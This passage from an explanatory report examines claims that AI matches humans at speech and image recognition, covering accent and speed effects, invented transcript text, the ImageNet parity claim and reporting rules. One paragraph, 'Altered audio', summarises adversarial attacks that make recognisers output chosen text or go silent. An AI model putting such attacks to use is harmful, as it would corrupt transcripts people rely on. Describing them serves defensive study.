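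Error rates differed less between accents than between conditions. Averaged over all six conditions, most of the recognisers had a gap of 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst of four groups: Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British speakers. The worst group varied by recogniser. Whisper Turbo made the most errors on southern English speakers (18.2%) and the fewest on non-British speakers (14.9%).

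The exception was Qwen3-ASR when it processed speech in one-second pieces, as a live assistant has to. Its word error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When the same model received each recording whole, its error rate for Scottish speakers was only 11.4%. A supplier's figures for complete recordings may therefore not apply to a live service.

Other tests support the view that an accent alone is no longer the main obstacle. In the study by Pekarek Rosin and colleagues, the four recognisers had average word error rates of 6 to 11% on collections with accented speech, 19 to 31% on those with noise, and 18 to 24% on spontaneous speech. The rates were only 3 to 6% on recordings of speakers with many different accents reading the same paragraph. Most of the collections combine several difficulties, so the averages can't fully separate their effects, but errors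 rose most where difficulties occurred together.

Speeding up speech can cause more recognition errors than an accent or noise. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded researchers discussing scientific papers, then played the recordings to three recognisers at one and a half times normal speed. For the Australian speaker, the word error rate of CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper for casual speech, rose from 5.1% to 25.6%. White noise raised it only to 10.9%. The error rate of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from 8.6% to 20.8% at the higher speed and to 14.1% with noise.

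Each accent had only one speaker, so the results are weak evidence about Australian or Indian English in general. CrisperWhisper's low starting figure is also suspect, because the team made its reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output. Any mistake the correctors missed would count as right for that model, and the other recognisers would be marked wrong for transcribing the same words correctly. The evidence for an effect of speed is stronger, since it appeared in all three recognisers. Many people follow recorded talks at this speed, but nobody tested listeners on these talks.

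The choice of measure can make such problems look smaller or larger than they are. McGuire tested Whisper on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English spoken by people with other first languages, and reports a match error rate of 5.4%, calling it close to human level. Pekarek Rosin's team also tested Whisper on L2-ARCTIC and reports a word error rate of 17.9%. McGuire's figure covers only single sentences read aloud, while the team's also includes storytelling, and word error rate penalises added words more heavily than match error rate does. The human level in McGuire's comparison comes from people transcribing different recordings, so it doesn't measure how well listeners understand the L2-ARCTIC speakers.

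### Speaker groups

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment is from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on recordings of Black and white Americans. Kuhn and colleagues report that the word error rate was almost twice as high for Black speakers, and all five recognisers showed a gap. Koenecke's team attributed most of the gap to how the systems processed sound and to a lack of Black speakers in the training data.

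Those systems predate Whisper, so the ratio does not measure the gap in a recogniser sold in 2026. Progress since then does not show that the gap has closed either, because an overall error rate can fall while one group's rate stays high. The British results also show that a gap can reappear when a developer changes how a model runs. To find the current gap, a supplier has to measure its present system on enough speakers from each group, with listeners familiar with how each group speaks.

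Recognisers still make far more errors on speakers with speech impairments. All four recognisers that Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested had word error rates of 26 to 32% on people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease. On children with a cleft lip and palate, the rates ranged from 170% to 668%. The children's recordings include single words and syllables from speech therapy, which are hard for anyone to identify without context. But error rates above 100% mean that the recognisers also added words nobody said, which a human listener wouldn't do.

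### Invented text

Error rates above 100% come from words that nobody said. A modern recogniser such as Whisper produces its transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the text so far. When the sound provides little information, the recogniser may rely mostly on the text so far. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase again and again, and in one case its word accuracy was −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word in the reference transcript. Pekarek Rosin's team saw recognisers mistake the language and write strings of Arabic or Korean characters.

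People fail differently from speech recognisers when they can't make out a word. In the noise experiment, participants could mark speech as incomprehensible, and Microsoft's transcribers tended to leave words out. Readers can see that something is missing when there is a gap, but not when a recogniser has filled it with a fluent invented sentence.

Averages can hide these failures or give them too much weight. De Oliveira and colleagues set every negative accuracy to zero before averaging, because a few transcripts would otherwise have dominated Whisper's score. This is reasonable when comparing average accuracy, but it scores a page of invented text no lower than a blank page. Testers should count transcripts with invented text separately, and should include silence, single words and very noisy recordings, where invention is most likely. Parakeet seems less prone to inventing text than the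 others, which Pekarek Rosin and colleagues attribute to how it builds up a transcript.

A short transcription error can do as much damage as a long stretch of invented text. In the NatWest study, recognisers sometimes turned "60 days" into "sixteen" or "six", and the bank's assistant then added up the customer's spending over the wrong period with no sign that anything was wrong. Each such error counts as one substitution, the same as writing "a" for "the".

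Word error rate still predicted fairly well which recognisers led to correct answers. But when Qwen3-ASR processed audio in one-second pieces with the loudest competing speaker, its word error rate was 49.8%, and the assistant still acted correctly on 67% of the requests. Most of the errors involved filler, and the recogniser usually transcribed key words such as "groceries" correctly. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate on the words that matter in the intended use, such as amounts, dates and names.

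### Altered audio

Speech recognisers are also open to deliberate attack. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner showed that they could make a recogniser of the time transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose, using changes so slight that the recording sounded almost the same to people. Training on varied web recordings has not removed the weakness. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second sound that made a Whisper model write nothing for over 97% of the recordings that followed it, although a person who hears a short noise before a sentence still hears the sentence.

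## How a claim of human-level recognition should be worded

Most people see a claim of human-level recognition in a press release, headline or chart, not in the paper behind it. These are shorter than the paper and leave out some of the conditions on the claim. The documents behind the 2015 image claim are public, so we can see which conditions each writer kept.

### From the paper to the headline

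In the body of their paper, He and colleagues described how the single annotator behind the 5.1% human error rate had worked, and warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. In the abstract, they named the test and gave both error rates, but left out the annotator, the 1,500 pictures and the warning.

The team also disclosed that it reached 4.94% by running each picture through all six networks at several sizes and in mirror image. Its best single network, run with a simpler procedure that used ten cropped views of each picture, had a top-5 error of 7.38% on the pictures meant for developers' checks. Someone who installed only that network and ran it the simpler way would have had a recogniser clearly worse than the annotator.

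Microsoft announced the result on its research blog on 10 February 2015. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, wrote that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify ImageNet's objects, and that "humans" had an error rate of 5.1%, although that figure came from one annotator. He also wrote of the algorithm "eclipsing human understanding", which a score for sorting photographs cannot establish, but he included the warning missing from the abstract in the same sentence. He quoted Jian Sun, one of the researchers, who said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, while computers sometimes fail at this but are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

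The evidence supports only half of VentureBeat's headline, *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google*. The networks beat Google's GoogLeNet by 1.72 percentage points on the same 100,000 pictures, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but their lead over the annotator was well within his margin of error. The reporter wrote in the story itself that the system outperformed humans "by one metric" and quoted the researchers' warning.

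### Stanford's AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that AI had surpassed human baselines "on a handful of benchmarks, such as image classification in 2015". Image classification is a task, and the benchmark was ImageNet. The report chose one benchmark to represent each of nine tasks, then used the task's name for the benchmark. The label "ImageNet Top-5" does appear in the key of the accompanying chart.

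The table compares that sentence with the earlier documents.

| Condition | Paper's body | Abstract | Microsoft's announcement | VentureBeat's story | AI Index sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test was ImageNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error was top-5 error | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One trained annotator | Yes | No | No | No | No |
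| Annotator labelled 1,500 pictures | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Result does not cover vision in general | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Microsoft and VentureBeat kept the general warning but left out the facts a reader would need to judge the comparison with people.

Read literally, the AI Index sentence is true. It names no system, and ResNet had clearly outscored the annotator by the end of 2015.

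The chart hides how little data the human score came from. To put nine tasks on one scale, the editors divided the best machine result of each year by the human result, so people always score 100%. If they used accuracy for this calculation, the score of ResNet, which had an error of 3.57%, is

$$\frac{100-3.57}{100-5.1}=\frac{96.43}{94.9}\approx 101.6\%$$

On this scale the February 2015 result is 100.2%, and a perfect system would reach only 105.4%. The chart shows the human baseline as a thin line, but including the annotator's margin of error would make it a band from about 98.8% to 101.2%, which contains the February result.

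The claim became broader as others repeated it. *Nature* reported on the Index under a headline that began "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised that headline two weeks later (Mitchell (2024), *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*). A United Nations University summary refers to "several benchmarks" in one sentence and to "superhuman performance in tasks such as image classification" in the next. A Fudan University article about the 2026 edition gives 2023 as the year AI outperformed humans on image classification, but the result dates from 2015.

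### The 2026 edition and a current comparison

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is worded more carefully. The editors write that leading systems meet or exceed "established human performance levels" on long-running benchmarks, including ImageNet. They also discuss faults in benchmarks at length and warn that a high score doesn't always make a system useful. Yet a heading in the same chapter describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance", without naming a test or a task.

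The chapter also has a newer comparison with people on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2%, while the best human expert scored 88.6%. The editors wrote that models had "reached or approached" the human level on several tests, including this one. The online overview, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), instead says that models "meet or exceed human baselines" on multimodal reasoning, although the chapter's figures put the best model 0.4 points behind. The overview may be right about a typical expert, but readers can't tell whether it means a typical expert or the best one.

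The chapter gives the task, the model and the month, and states that the human score is the best expert's. It omits the number of experts, their time limit and whether they could look things up. It also gives no margin of error, which matters because the gap is so small. A test would need about 25,000 questions for a score near 88% to have a margin of 0.4 points.

The chapter also gives no MMMU scores for altered pictures or for questions without their pictures. Saxena and colleagues found that models often answered questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, from the text alone. A model that matches experts on MMMU may therefore rely more on knowledge and reasoning than on recognising what is in the pictures.

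People are far ahead on another test in the same chapter, ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock-face designs. People read the clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for GPT-5.4, the best model of March 2026. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours. The chapter doesn't describe the people here either, but those details are unlikely to change the conclusion when the gap is about 40 points. The chapter also gives the model's score as 50.1% in one place and the human score as 90.7% in another. These discrepancies hardly matter for ClockBench, but on MMMU a change of half a point could put the model ahead of the expert.

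### The case for such claims

A shared test can measure progress even without a human score. Kaiming He's team had an error rate of 8.06% in the 2014 competition and 4.94% on the same test a few months later. The error rate fell in 824 of the 1,000 categories and rose in 49. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that most benchmarks are public, so other people can check the results. Kearns adds that policymakers can use clear scores to see how well current systems perform, and researchers can use them to see which problems remain.

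In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, similarly defends standard datasets because they let researchers quickly confirm or refute a result. He treats whether the wider conclusions hold up when the experiment changes as a separate question. Other researchers can check the score of 4.94% by running the networks on ImageNet again, but they need new pictures and more people to check a claim that machines classify images better than people.

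Researchers can also fairly reply that they stated the limits, as He's team did. A narrow claim can still be useful. A farmer who wants an app to identify sheep breeds may not mind if it sometimes mistakes a cow for a sheep.

The narrow claim still has to match how the system will be used. Eckel connected the team's work to OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, where users would be able to search their photographs for "dogs" or "beach". These are broad categories, and Sun had just said that computers still made mistakes with such simple distinctions. Success at telling 120 breeds of dog apart in a test is weak evidence of how well a system finds all the dogs in someone's photographs.

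### The case against them

Mitchell argues that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at that ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics", because they describe what the makers hope the test measures. She gives several reasons why the test may not measure it. The test items, or similar ones, may have been in the training data. The system may use a shortcut, as a skin-cancer classifier did when it relied on the rulers that appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. And a score that would predict how well a person does in practice may not do so for a machine.

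The concern that test items were in the training data does not apply to the 2015 result, because He's team trained only on the supplied pictures and had no access to the test labels. It is more serious for models trained on data from the web. ImageNet classifiers also relied on shortcuts, and their scores predicted practical performance poorly, as tests on new pictures later confirmed.

Kearns defends benchmarks but agrees with much of this. He writes that researchers mostly report scores as if they were abilities, although users care about whether a system can do the task. He proposes combining many benchmarks in a statistical model that estimates the underlying abilities.

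Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* traces *Nature*'s headline to Karpathy's 1,500 pictures. Karlsson concedes that the AI Index's wording about a "human baseline" on a "benchmark" is technically true, but argues that without more context people were bound to misread it. The summaries in *Nature* and from UNU support his argument.

Karlsson's title also leaves out the conditions. Part of his evidence is that Google's recogniser got three pictures wrong, but he had set out to fool it, so this doesn't show how often it fails. He also concludes from ImageNetV2 that models are good only at recognising ImageNet's own pictures, though the best classifier got 72% of the new pictures right at its first guess. Anyone who denies parity, like anyone who claims it, should state the task, the people and the conditions.

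### What a sound claim states

Researchers in a neighbouring field have already written rules for reporting comparisons between models and people. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on how developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Citing a review by Wei and colleagues, they note that developers sometimes claim a score "above human average" without saying how expert the people were. They therefore ask developers to describe how they recruited and tested the people, and how the human test differed from the model's.

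Several of their requirements also suit recognition. A sound parity claim states:

- the task, the data, the scoring rule and the exact system
- who the people were, how many took part and how they were tested
- the margin of error for both scores
- the results under named changes to the input, for people as well as the machine
- the worst result the testers found
- what they did not test

McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers what result would count against their conclusion. To support a claim of parity, testers should decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal, because a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Karpathy's test, for example, was too small to establish that he and a machine were within half a point of each other.

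### Two claims reworded

With these conditions, the 2015 image claim becomes:

> Six networks used together had a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet's 100,000 test pictures, which cover 1,000 categories. One trained annotator, with example pictures and no time limit, had an error of 5.1% on 1,500 of them. The margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points for the networks and 1.1 for the annotator, so these scores do not show which was better. The networks did worst on letter openers, missing 49% of them. The team reported no results on newly collected, degraded or deliberately altered pictures.

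A headline has no room for all of this, but it could still read "Networks about level with one trained annotator at sorting photographs".

Microsoft's speech claim of 2016 was that its technology recognised the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". Reworded with the revised figures and IBM's later measurement, it becomes:

> On recorded telephone calls between strangers, Microsoft's system had a word error rate of 5.8%. Commercial transcribers, who heard the calls in short fragments, had 5.9%, and the difference is not statistically significant. On calls between friends and relatives the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%, but a more careful transcriber, who could hear whole calls, had 6.8%. The system's worst result was 64.7%, for a speaker who shared a telephone line. The comparison included no tests in the noise of a party or a motorway.

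### A claim that meets most of the conditions

Some claims that a machine does better than people hold up well against this list. From the results of de Oliveira and colleagues, a supplier could write:

> Parakeet transcribed 95.0% of the words in noisy recordings correctly. Twenty listeners, who could replay each recording, transcribed 85.6% correctly. Parakeet also did better than the listeners on clean recordings and on recordings processed by noise-removal programs. Its worst result was 73.4%, with one of those programs, compared with 69.0% for the listeners. The study did not compare Parakeet with professional transcribers.

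This wording still needs a margin of error that allows for there being only 20 listeners.

A company whose office staff type up noisy recordings could reasonably use this result to decide whether to try Parakeet, but one that employs professional transcribers would first have to test Parakeet against them.
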